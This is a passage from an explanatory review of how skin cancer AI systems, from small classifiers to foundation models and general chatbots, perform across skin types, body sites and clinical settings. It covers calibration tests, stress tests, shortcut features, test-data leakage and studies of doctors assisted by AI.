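Unlike the thresholds that failed on DDI, this one kept its overall sensitivity, but its false positive rate varied by body site and skin type. The model flagged 83% of the non-melanomas on the head and neck and 55% of those on the torso, even though the AUCs for the two areas were almost the same. It also flagged a larger share of non-melanomas on type I skin than on type III, a difference that remained significant after adjustment for age and sex. Sun damage may be part of the reason, since specificity was 33% where the surrounding skin showed damage and 60% where it did not.

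Two of the three melanomas the model missed were on type I skin. That group had only 16 melanomas, so the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity on type I skin is wide, from 64% to 97%.

### How equal AUCs can hide missed cancers

A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match what happens to that group's members. If p̂ is the predicted probability, Y is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, and A is the group, then for every score s and group a:

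P(Y = 1 | p̂ = s, A = a) = s

Suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated for 1,000 lesions in group A. Group B has identical lesions, but the classifier halves all its scores there:

| Lesions in each group | Cancers | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving every score in group B leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC is 0.90 in both groups. With a shared threshold of 0.15, the classifier flags 100 of the 107 cancers in group A (93%) and 60 of the 107 in group B (56%). A calibration check would show the problem, because the scores in group B add up to 53.5 expected cancers, half the real number.

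Doubling group B's scores or halving its threshold would completely fix the problem in this example, but either change requires the clinic to know each patient's group. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes separate thresholds by skin type for the related task of outlining lesions, where a shared threshold can leave out part of a lesion on dark skin.

### Searching for a miscalibrated group

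Checking calibration for a few named groups can miss a problem in a combination, such as older women with lesions on the leg. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed the test that the audit uses to search for such groups. It first trains helper models on part of the data to predict the classifier's error, ĝ, from each patient's characteristics. To look for underestimated risk, the auditor sorts the remaining patients by predicted error, largest first, and keeps a running total:

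total = Σ (y − p̂) × ĝ

Here y is the actual diagnosis. If the classifier underestimates some group's risk, the sum rises as it passes through that group. The test statistic is the highest value the sum reaches. To see how high it would get by chance, the auditor replaces the real diagnoses with random ones drawn from the classifier's probabilities and repeats the calculation many times.

For example, suppose a classifier gives each of 100 older patients a 10% risk of melanoma, and 20 of them have it. If each patient's risk really were 10%, chance would produce 20 or more melanomas in only about one in 500 such groups, so the classifier has very probably underestimated their risk.

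Dominique and colleagues gave the helper models age, sex, body site, hospital, skin type where available, and some of the numbers the classifier computes from the image. In both collections, the winner significantly overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others. On the contest images, the statistic was 127.3 for overestimation and 8.5 for underestimation. To find out which characteristics mattered, they shuffled each one among patients and measured how far the statistic fell. The winner's own prediction mattered most, followed by age.

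Some overestimation was to be expected because, by Ha and colleagues' figures, melanomas made up about 9% of their training images, compared with 2.4% of the test images. Correcting the scores for a new disease mix, as Google did at Stanford, might remove much of the error. The paper does not say whether the audited scores were averaged ranks. If they were, the test was also bound to find overestimation. The result for age has a plausible explanation too. Melanomas made up 1.3% of the images of patients under 50 and 3.4% of those of older patients, so a network that gives too little weight to age will tend to overestimate the younger group's risk.

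The test's verdict is also stricter than it sounds. Feng and colleagues allow the auditor to set a tolerance δ, so that only errors larger than δ count:

|predicted risk − true risk| > δ

The audit set δ, the tolerance for error, to zero, so even tiny errors could make the winner fail. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls perfect calibration for every combination of characteristics practically unachievable, and describes plotting predicted against observed risk for chosen subgroups as an intermediate option. The audit does not report predicted and observed rates for each group, so the size of the errors is unknown.

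Skin type was not a strong factor in the calibration results. This finding provides almost no evidence about dark skin, because the only collection with skin type labels had 22 lesions on type IV skin and none on types V or VI.

A smaller experiment did include the darkest types. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained networks on 165 photographs from DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, balanced by skin type, and tested them on 50 photographs from each group. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts images into bins by score and averages the mismatch:

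error = Σ (share of images in bin) × |average score in bin − share of cancers in bin|

The calibration error was 0.21 for types I–II, 0.16 for types III–IV and 0.13 for types V–VI, so calibration was best on the darkest skin. But with 50 images spread over ten bins, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an error of around 0.1. The Fitzpatrick17k cancers in this experiment were all basal or squamous cell carcinomas, so the result may not apply to melanoma. Calibration error can also be low when a classifier misses many cancers. In the example above, the classifier misses 44% of the cancers in group B, but its calibration error for that group is only 0.05 because most lesions are harmless and have scores near zero.

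### Photographing the same lesion twice

In a stress test, researchers change an image in a way that should not affect the diagnosis and check whether the model's answer changes. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, applied such tests to networks they had trained to tell melanomas from moles. The networks performed about as well as or better than dermatologists by the usual measures. The team then used seven test sets, three selected for good picture quality and four from ordinary clinical practice.

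Although the team had calibrated the main network on development data, it was overconfident on photographs that a veterans' hospital had received for remote diagnosis. Its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. Of the 79 lesions in that collection with more than one photograph, the network classified 24 (30%) as melanoma in one photograph and as a mole in another.

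Rotating or mirroring a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, also changed the network's answer for 16 of the 101 lesions in the veterans' set and for 6.5% to 22% of lesions across the test sets. The median change in predicted probability was only 0.014, so many of these lesions were probably close to the threshold. The network also labeled two unfamiliar growths as melanoma with as much confidence as it did real melanomas. Training a version that could decline to answer did not help.

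These networks are several years old, and developers can remove some of the instability. Marchetti and colleagues report that the 2020 winner averages its scores over four rotations of each image and their mirror images, so a quarter turn can't change the result. Young and colleagues found that a similar kind of averaging did not raise AUC, but AUC does not measure stability. Averaging copies of one photograph cannot guarantee the same result on a second photograph with different lighting or focus.

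Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) warns that simple image changes resemble those developers already use in training, so the results can overstate how well a model will perform on images from a new scanner or new patients. It proposes using an image generator to simulate differences in scanners and patients instead. Young's team had data mostly from older white patients, with too few dark-skinned patients to compare results by skin tone.

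### Ink, rulers and dark corners

Some alterations test whether a model relies on shortcuts, which are features that accompany a diagnosis in the training images without being signs of the disease. Ink around suspicious moles is one example, and Attia and Mukherjee note that doctors also tend to put a ruler beside lesions that worry them. Shortcuts are a kind of coverage gap, because the training data contain too few harmless lesions with ink or a ruler beside them.

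Julia Winkler's team ran the original experiment on ink, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with violet ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. A network with approval for medical use in Europe gave these results:

| Images | Melanomas flagged | Moles flagged | AUC |
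|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, while AUC fell by less than 0.05. Because each lesion served as its own control, differences between patients cannot explain the result. Winkler's team suggest that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas, but the experiment did not test this. *ICON decomposition* (2026) supports the general idea with a network trained on altered ISIC images, which learned to treat a microscope artefact as a sign of melanoma and relied on the artefact more as it became more common.

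Image borders can have the same effect. A dermatoscope's lens often leaves dark corners in an image, and their shape varies between devices, so a network can use them to identify the clinic. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) found that a melanoma classifier tended to label images with dark corners as melanoma. The healthy skin around a lesion can also become a shortcut if the training images of one diagnosis show lighter skin than those of other diagnoses.

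A shortcut can affect light and dark skin differently. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes both pictures and text. When they added a few diagnosed examples to its instructions, its results on DDI improved for dark skin and worsened for light skin. To find out why, they searched its internal calculations for visual concepts that raised its estimate of cancer. Two of the strongest, "tattoo" and "purpura", corresponded to blue and purple ink.

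Janizek and colleagues then added ink dots to computer-generated pictures of skin. Without examples in the instructions, the dots raised the model's estimate on both light and dark skin. With examples, the dots raised it only on dark skin. They suggest that the distribution of ink may have differed across skin types in the example pictures. The experiment shows that the model responds to ink, but it doesn't measure how many real patients the model would misdiagnose as a result.

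### What each test needs

| Test | Diagnoses | Group membership | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC by group | Yes | Yes | Cancers and harmless lesions that are harder to tell apart in one group |
| Sensitivity and specificity by group | Yes | Yes | More missed cancers or false alarms at the threshold in use |
| Calibration by group | Yes | Yes | Risks that are too high or too low for a named group |
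| Feng and colleagues' test | Yes | No named groups, but patient or image data to search | A miscalibrated group that nobody had named |
| Repeated or altered photographs | No | No | Answers that change when the lesion has not |
| Added ink or rulers | No | Only to compare groups | Reliance on a known shortcut |

A clinic can check a new product's consistency on the first day, before it has any biopsy results, by photographing lesions twice and comparing the model's answers. But without diagnoses, the clinic cannot tell which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and a model that called every lesion harmless would pass.

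Testing how many cancers a model misses takes far more data. Marchetti and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 melanomas for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 90%, if it was really 95%. Repeating that test for each skin type would take 86 melanomas in every group. In about nine months at a major cancer centre, they collected 16 melanomas on type I skin, three on type IV and none on types V or VI.

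## Foundation models and general chatbots on skin images

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Some dermatology foundation models have learned from millions of skin images, while general chatbots such as ChatGPT have learned from far more images and text of every kind. Broad training can help with unfamiliar diseases, as it did for DermLIP and MONET in Kunwor and colleagues' experiment. There is much less evidence that it has made performance more equal across skin types. The best-known dermatology model's developers describe its accuracy as consistent across skin tones, but a model can be accurate overall and still miss cancers. In early 2026, two leading chatbots did far worse on cancers in dark skin than on cancers in light skin, although the kinds of cancer also differed.

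### How PanDerm learns from unlabelled images

In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called PanDerm on 2,149,706 images without using any diagnoses. About 35% of the images were small crops from whole-body photographs, 25% showed tissue under a microscope, 21% were clinical photographs and 18% were dermoscopic images.

The training program hides half of each image. A second network, CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions, receives the whole image and turns each small patch into a list of numbers. PanDerm receives only the visible half and has to predict CLIP's numbers for all the patches:

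penalty = mismatch on visible patches + mismatch on hidden patches

If the hidden patch contains part of a mole's border, the best clues are the rest of the border and the pigment next to it. PanDerm therefore learns what skin lesions tend to look like before developers train it on any diagnoses. To adapt it to a task, developers train a simple formula on its output with labelled images, or fine-tune the whole network. On four representative collections, PanDerm matched rival models with 10–30% of the labelled images. This could help groups of patients with few labelled images.

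The unlabelled images also have coverage gaps. Nearly all the dermoscopic images and about two thirds of the clinical photographs came from Australia and New Zealand, where most skin cancer patients have light skin. The remaining clinical photographs came from two teaching collections that cover a wide range of diseases.

Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe PanDerm's performance as consistent across skin tones, ages, sexes and body sites, though they caution that this mainly refers to overall accuracy and not to individual diseases. Overall accuracy is a weak test of whether a model works equally well for different groups. On DDI, the Stanford collection, a program that called every lesion harmless would be right for 76% of lesions on skin types I–II and 77% on types V–VI.

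The PanDerm team's own task on DDI was to separate melanoma from everything else, which puts carcinomas and skin lymphomas in the same class as harmless moles. A model could do well on this task without recognising the uncommon cancers that dominate DDI's dark-skin group, so a good score would not show that PanDerm avoids the errors the Stanford audit found.

### PanDerm against 652 doctors

Julien Anriot and colleagues tested PanDerm on harder cases in a study published in *JAMA Dermatology*. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes the design. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 doctors took an online test based on 1,117 cases. Each case had at least one clinical photograph and one dermoscopic image, along with the patient's details and the history of the lesion. Anriot's team deliberately included uncommon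 and difficult lesions, and kept the uneven picture quality of ordinary practice. Doctors and models chose among nine diagnostic categories:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Doctors with less than 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Doctors with more than 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

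The dermoscopic version of PanDerm beat doctors with less than three years of experience and matched those with three to ten. The most experienced doctors scored two points higher than PanDerm, a small but statistically significant difference. Adding photographs and patient details made PanDerm less accurate.

PanDerm separated benign from malignant lesions better than the doctors' combined judgement did, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.78. Its specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy 82%, which implies a sensitivity of about 2 × 82 − 94 = 70%, so at that threshold it would miss roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 65% for the doctors as a whole, but the experts had the highest sensitivity of all. PanDerm's specificity is high enough to allow a lower threshold, which would catch more cancers.

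LaGrego reports the results by doctors' experience, not by patients' skin type. The results are good evidence about rare and atypical lesions, but they can't show whether PanDerm works equally well on dark skin.

### Worst-group scores

One way to measure evenness is to report accuracy for the group with the worst results. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, used this measure for a model designed to be even. SkinGPT-R1 describes the picture, explains its reasoning and names a diagnosis. It learned partly by imitating PanDerm's image features. It also contains eight small networks, called experts, and uses two of them at a time. The choice depends on the image and on an estimate of skin tone:

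expert scores = image features × W₁ + estimated skin tone × W₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and the two experts with the highest scores process the image features. An algorithm estimated skin tone from the colours in each training image and assigned it to one of three classes. A shadow can lead to a false estimate of dark skin, as it can with ITA.

Shen and colleagues tested SkinGPT-R1 on 3,333 Fitzpatrick17k images of ten common diseases. It was right on 55.0% of type V images and 54.9% of type VI, compared with 30.9% and 28.1% for MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model from Google. MedGemma did worst on type VI, while SkinGPT-R1 did worst on type I, the lightest skin, at 41.4%. That was 13 points above MedGemma's worst score, but SkinGPT-R1's accuracy was still uneven, with type I almost 14 points below type V.

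Part of the improvement on dark skin may come from the training data, which included 8,220 images of disease on black skin. The experts also seem to help, because removing them lowered accuracy most on skin types V and VI.

On DDI, the worst-group score was 7.1%. Shen and colleagues call this a fivefold improvement over LLaVA-Med, an older medical model that scored 1.4% on types V and VI. In a group of 207 images, that means about 15 correct diagnoses instead of three. DDI is hard because it contains many uncommon diseases, but a model that misdiagnoses 93% of a group's images is still of little use to that group.

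### Fairness ratios

Another common measure divides the lowest group accuracy by the highest:

fairness ratio = lowest group accuracy / highest group accuracy

A ratio of 1 means that accuracy is the same for every group, even if it is very low. A model that is right on 20% of light-skin images and 20% of dark-skin images has a ratio of 1. A model that is right on 80% and 64% has a ratio of only 0.8, though it is far more accurate for both groups.

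Real models show the same problem. Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DermoGPT*, tested their own dermatology model and 16 others on 654 multiple-choice questions about DDI images. Each question had four possible diagnoses, so guessing would score 25%. They report overall accuracy and the fairness ratio. Overall accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest group accuracies, which makes it possible to calculate limits for both:

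lowest group accuracy ≥ ratio × overall accuracy

highest group accuracy ≤ overall accuracy / ratio

| | Overall accuracy | Fairness ratio | Worst group, at least | Best group, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 39.5% | 0.92 | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.1% | 0.89 | 45.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.9% | 0.97 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 0.80 | 47.3% | 74.0% |
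| DermoGPT | 63.0% | 0.94 | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Dermatologists | 86.0% | 0.94 | 80.8% | 91.5% |

Nemotron-Nano has a much better fairness ratio than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but patients of every skin type would have been better off with Gemini. Its accuracy was at least 47.3% in every skin-type group, while Nemotron-Nano's was at most 42.7% in any group. DermoGPT and the dermatologists have the same ratio, although the dermatologists were 23 percentage points more accurate.

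Ru and colleagues built DermoGPT by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on descriptions, reasoning and diagnoses for skin images from public collections. DermoGPT performed better on its worst skin-type group than Qwen3-VL-8B did on its best, so the extra training improved performance for every skin type.

DermoGPT's ratio of 0.94 is harder to interpret, because a model with a true accuracy of 63% on all three of DDI's skin-type groups would still have an average ratio of about 0.92 due to chance differences between the groups. DermoGPT may therefore be equally accurate on all three groups, or it may have a gap of several percentage points that a test of this size can't detect. Gemini's 0.80 is lower than chance would usually produce. Multiple-choice accuracy also counts a missed cancer the same as any other mistake, so none of these ratios shows whether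 the models miss more cancers on dark skin. Ru and colleagues recommend reporting each group's accuracy beside the ratio.

### ChatGPT and Gemini on DDI

In a 2025 test included in Dowie's review, a team led by Patel Housley tried ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. The test included only a handful of melanomas per skin-type group, but its accuracy figures are more reliable, at 71% on types I–II (interval 62–78%) and 42% on types V–VI (30–54%). With so few melanomas, most of the errors behind that gap must have been false alarms. The chatbot had no information about the patient's history or where on the body the lesion was.

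Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran a larger test in February and March 2026. They gave all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. A chatbot scored three points if the correct diagnosis came first, two if it came second, one if it came third and none if it was missing. The average scores were:

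| | I–II | III–IV | V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, cancers | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, cancers | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT, harmless lesions | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Gemini, harmless lesions | 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.96 |

Both chatbots scored much lower on cancers in skin types V and VI, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On harmless lesions, neither chatbot's scores differed significantly between the lightest and darkest groups. An average over all lesions would have hidden much of this gap.

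The disease mix could explain a lot of it. Gemini left the confirmed cancer off its list in 42 of the 97 cases on types I–II and V–VI combined. Bhagwat and colleagues don't divide the 42 between the two groups, but the average scores narrow down the possibilities. Gemini's average of 2.10 on 49 cancers is a total of 103 points. At three points each, it needed at least 35 correct diagnoses on light skin to earn them, which leaves at most 20 of its 55 correct diagnoses for dark skin. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

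| | I–II | III–IV | V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 49 | 74 | 48 |
| Uncommon cancers | 7 | 9 | 32 |
| Missing from Gemini's list | 5–14 | 13 | 28–37 |
| Missing from ChatGPT's list | 18–26 | 31 | 29–37 |

Gemini failed to name at least 58% of the cancers on dark skin and at most 29% of those on light skin. But in each group, the number it failed to name was close to the number of uncommon cancers. Gemini may have recognised most common cancers on any skin and almost no uncommon ones, but the totals aren't enough to prove this, since some of the cancers it missed may have been common. ChatGPT's failures matched the number of uncommon cancers less closely, because it also failed to name many common cancers on lighter skin. Scores for common cancers alone, which the Stanford team reported for its three classifiers, would help separate the effect of cancer type from that of skin tone.

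A chatbot that missed the correct diagnosis may still have listed a different cancer, so it wouldn't necessarily have reassured the patient. Bhagwat and colleagues also counted how often at least one of a chatbot's three diagnoses was a cancer. By that measure, Gemini's sensitivity was 81% and its specificity 23%, while ChatGPT's were 67% and 43%. The balanced accuracies are 52% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Gemini listed a cancer for more than three quarters of the harmless lesions. Its specificity might be higher on plainly harmless moles, which DDI lacks.

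The study mainly tested whether telling a chatbot the patient's skin type helps, and found that it made no significant difference. A badly wrong label, such as type V–VI for a patient with type I–II, may do harm. With such labels, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list in ten cases and added it in two. That result only just reached significance, and Gemini showed no such effect.

### Newer chatbots and a small network

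In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two newer models. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 biopsied lesions. He compared them with Inception v3, a small convolutional network from 2015 that he had fine-tuned for about 20 minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC archive. All three chose among six diagnoses, and the chatbots could also answer "unsure":

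| Correct diagnoses | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All (200) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, but the three melanoma results are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra labeled every basal cell carcinoma correctly, but it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions in all, including 14 of the 30 melanomas, so its perfect score overstates how well it recognizes the disease. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly overdiagnosed actinic keratosis.

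The small network had an advantage because the test lesions came from MILK10k, an ISIC collection, and so resembled its training images. Lynch removed the test lesions, and every other picture of the same patients, from the training data, but the network had still trained on similar images. The result shows that training on the right kind of image can outweigh a huge amount of general training, but not that the small network would win on smartphone pictures from another country.

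The test also does not show how the three models compare on dark skin. Lynch's main results are broken down by diagnosis, and MILK10k has no melanoma images for many combinations of age, sex and skin type. The newest of these chatbot results by skin type are therefore the ones for ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models may perform more or less evenly across skin types, and a higher overall score would not show which.

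### Undisclosed training data

The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish lists of their training images, so outsiders can't count how many show melanoma on dark skin. Nor can they repeat the training with a different mix of images, as Alloula and colleagues did with HAM10000. An auditor can measure a gap in performance but has no direct way to trace it to missing data.

Because Bhagwat and colleagues tested the chatbots through websites, they could not see whether the sites had compressed the pictures, what hidden instructions the chatbots had received or which model version had answered. They asked each question once, so they could not tell how much the answers would vary. Their results describe two products in early 2026, and companies can change such products without notice.

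PanDerm is easier to examine. According to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, it is still at the research stage, but hospitals can download its weights and fine-tune it on their own data. A hospital could therefore keep one version fixed and test it by skin type on images of its own patients, without sending those images to a company.

### Test images that enter the training data

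Researchers need shared test sets to compare models easily, but once a test set is public, developers can also train on it. DermoGPT's training collection draws on 14 public sources, including Fitzpatrick17k and MIDAS, which other teams have used as tests. Test images can also enter training data by accident. Yan and colleagues point out that a rival model, SwAVDerm, was trained on skin images from the web that included some from the ISIC archive and DermNet, two sources of common benchmarks. Fitzpatrick17k consists entirely of images from online atlases, so any training set collected from the web may include them.

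Leakage can hide a gap between groups as well as raise the total. Suppose that a model finds 80% of new cancers on light skin and 50% on dark skin, and always answers correctly on images from its training data. If 40% of the test images in both groups have leaked, the measured sensitivities are:

light skin: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%

dark skin: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. If 20% of the light-skin images and 40% of the dark-skin images have leaked, the results are 84% and 70%, a gap of 14 points. Uneven leakage is plausible because public images of dark skin are scarce, so developers who want to improve their models' coverage will all use the same few collections.

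To limit overlap between DermoGPT's training and test data, Ru and colleagues kept all images of a patient on the same side of the split, excluded DDI from training and removed near-duplicates by perceptual hashing. This method reduces each image to a short string of bits, and the team treated two images as copies if their strings differed in at most two places. These steps apply only to the images the team added, so they can't rule out that Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL-8B on some of the test images.

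Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, so it casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. DDI has been public since 2022 and MILK10k since 2025. If the chatbots trained on them, their true performance on new patients is probably even lower than Lynch and Bhagwat et al. found. The safest test uses pictures taken after the model's training ended.

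## Doctors assisted by AI on light and dark skin

Audits measure the accuracy of a model's answers, but in many clinics a doctor sees the answer and then makes the decision. A model that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still lead to unequal diagnoses if doctors use its good advice less often for one group of patients. Matthew Groh, who also led the work on Fitzpatrick17k, tested this in an experiment published in 2024. With AI help, general practitioners improved more on light skin than on dark skin, although the AI was equally accurate on both.

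### How equal advice can lead to unequal decisions

Suppose that doctors see 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and that on their own they diagnose 20 correctly in each group. The AI is right about 50 patients in each group, including half of those the doctors got right and half of those they got wrong. The doctors accept correct advice less often for dark skin, and wrong advice talks them out of a correct diagnosis more often:

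| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right without help | 20 | 20 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 40 | 40 |
| Correct advice accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Correct diagnosis abandoned | 1 | 3 |
| Right with help | 49 | 37 |

In each group, the final number is:

right with help = right without help + correct advice accepted − correct diagnoses abandoned

With AI assistance, doctors become more accurate on both light and dark skin, and their overall accuracy rises from 20% to 43%. The AI alone is 50% accurate on both. Neither measure shows the new gap of 12 percentage points between doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin.

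If doctors used the advice equally well for everyone, it would tend to narrow an existing gap, because the group with more initial errors has more errors to correct. Suppose the doctors start at 20% on light skin and 16% on dark skin, the AI corrects half of their errors if they listen, and they accept 75% of its corrections. If they never abandon a correct diagnosis, they end at:

light skin: 20% + 0.5 × 80% × 0.75 = 50%

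dark skin: 16% + 0.5 × 84% × 0.75 = 47.5%

The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.5. It would stay at 4 points if doctors accepted about 71% of the corrections on dark skin, and widen to almost 9 if they accepted 60%. A fairly small difference in acceptance would therefore cancel the narrowing.

A gap can also widen when doctors accept advice equally often on light and dark skin. In the table, the AI's correct answers on dark skin could have included all 20 patients whom the doctors had already diagnosed correctly. Its accuracy would still have been 50%, but it could have corrected only 30 diagnoses instead of 40. A model's accuracy does not measure how often it is right when the doctor is wrong, which is what matters to the patient.

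### The experiment with more than 1,000 doctors

Groh's team collected 364 images of 46 skin diseases from textbooks and other sources, according to MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*. Most showed one of eight diseases, including atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like an inflammatory disease. Many of these diseases look different on light and dark skin.

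The participants were 389 dermatologists, 116 dermatologists in training, 459 general practitioners and 154 other doctors. Each doctor saw ten images and named up to three possible diseases per image. They also said whether they would send the patient for a biopsy, and general practitioners said whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist.

The team trained an AI on about 30,000 images to choose among the eight main diseases and a ninth category for everything else. It was right 47% of the time. To find out how doctors would respond to a better system, the team made a second version and artificially raised its accuracy to 84%. Both versions were equally accurate on light and dark skin. The 47% is not directly comparable with the doctors' results, because the AI chose among nine answers and the doctors could name any disease.

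| | All images, without help | Darker skin, without help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 38% | 34% | up to 60% |
| General practitioners | 19% | about 15% | up to 47% |

Dermatologists and general practitioners were both about four percentage points less accurate on darker skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). This means dermatologists lost about a tenth of their correct diagnoses and general practitioners about a fifth. The Hospitalist reports that AI improved dermatologists' performance by 33% and general practitioners' by 69%. These figures cannot refer to the same measure as the table, because a 33% increase on the dermatologists' 38% would give 51%, not the table's 60%.

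AI help improved dermatologists' results about as much on dark skin as on light skin. It improved general practitioners' results less on dark skin, so the gap between their results on light and dark skin widened. Ding and colleagues likewise report that, with AI help, general practitioners' first diagnoses were still significantly less accurate on dark skin, while the difference for dermatologists was not significant. A non-significant difference does not show that the dermatologists' gap had closed.

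Groh suggests that general practitioners know less about how diseases look on different shades of skin, and so cannot tell which suggestions to rule out. This idea fits the finding that doctors rarely adopted incorrect suggestions. Groh attributes that finding to their skill at excluding diseases, which depends on knowing what a disease should look like. But an AI that offered fewer useful corrections on dark skin would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations requires comparing, between light and dark skin, how often doctors accepted the AI's advice when they were wrong and it was right.

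Doctors also adjusted their trust with experience, accepting more suggestions from the 84% version after it had given them a few correct answers. In practice, a general practitioner with few dark-skinned patients would have little chance to learn how far to trust a product on dark skin.

On darker skin, dermatologists were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for T-cell lymphoma and more likely to recommend one for harmless conditions. A missed biopsy can delay treatment, and it keeps the cancer out of any collection with biopsy-confirmed labels. This gap in the data adds to the errors dermatologists make when they label photographs of dark skin.

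### What an online test leaves out

The doctors worked from images alone. Rosalind Picard, the study's senior author, points out that in person a doctor can look at the skin from several angles and control the lighting. A doctor can also ask about symptoms or a tick bite, which might help most where redness is hard to see. The gap could therefore be smaller in a clinic than in the experiment, or larger if doctors under time pressure check the AI's suggestions less carefully. The experiment followed no patients, so it does not establish whether a wrong answer would have led to harm or been corrected at a second visit.

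The large number of doctors does not make up for the small number of images. If 459 general practitioners each judge ten of 364 images, each image receives about 13 judgements, which is enough for a good estimate of how doctors perform on these images. But if the images of Lyme disease on dark skin happened to show unusual cases, adding another thousand doctors would not correct the error. Textbook images may also be clearer than the ones patients send.

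*Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary from August 2026, similarly objects that reader studies in general use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. It also cites an earlier study led by Philipp Tschandl, in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors or AI alone, and the least experienced doctors gained most. That makes inexperienced doctors the most obvious customers for AI assistance, but in Groh's experiment the non-specialists were the ones whose gains were uneven.

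### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Ding and colleagues included 16 studies after a search on 1 June 2026, and only Groh's tested AI assistance. They found that the assessors' own skin type did not significantly affect performance, which suggests that training and experience matter more.

Two months later, Orson Xu's team published a study in *Nature Medicine* of a wider range of users, testing nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, members of the public decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. The AI gave its prediction alone or added similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation written by a language model. The team had trained the AI to perform evenly across skin tones.

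With this AI, differences in accuracy between skin tones shrank, whereas they grew for Groh's general practitioners. The model's equal accuracy across skin tones cannot be the whole reason, since Groh's model was equally accurate too. Deference may be part of the reason, as Zewe reports that members of the public improved largely because they deferred to the AI. Someone who always follows the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI in each group, so if the AI is equally accurate across skin tones, that person is too. A doctor who accepts only some suggestions also relies on their own judgement, which may be better on light skin.

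Deference has a cost when the AI is wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that explanations from a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, and p is the AI's accuracy, the average effect is:

change in accuracy = 13 × p − 21 × (1 − p)

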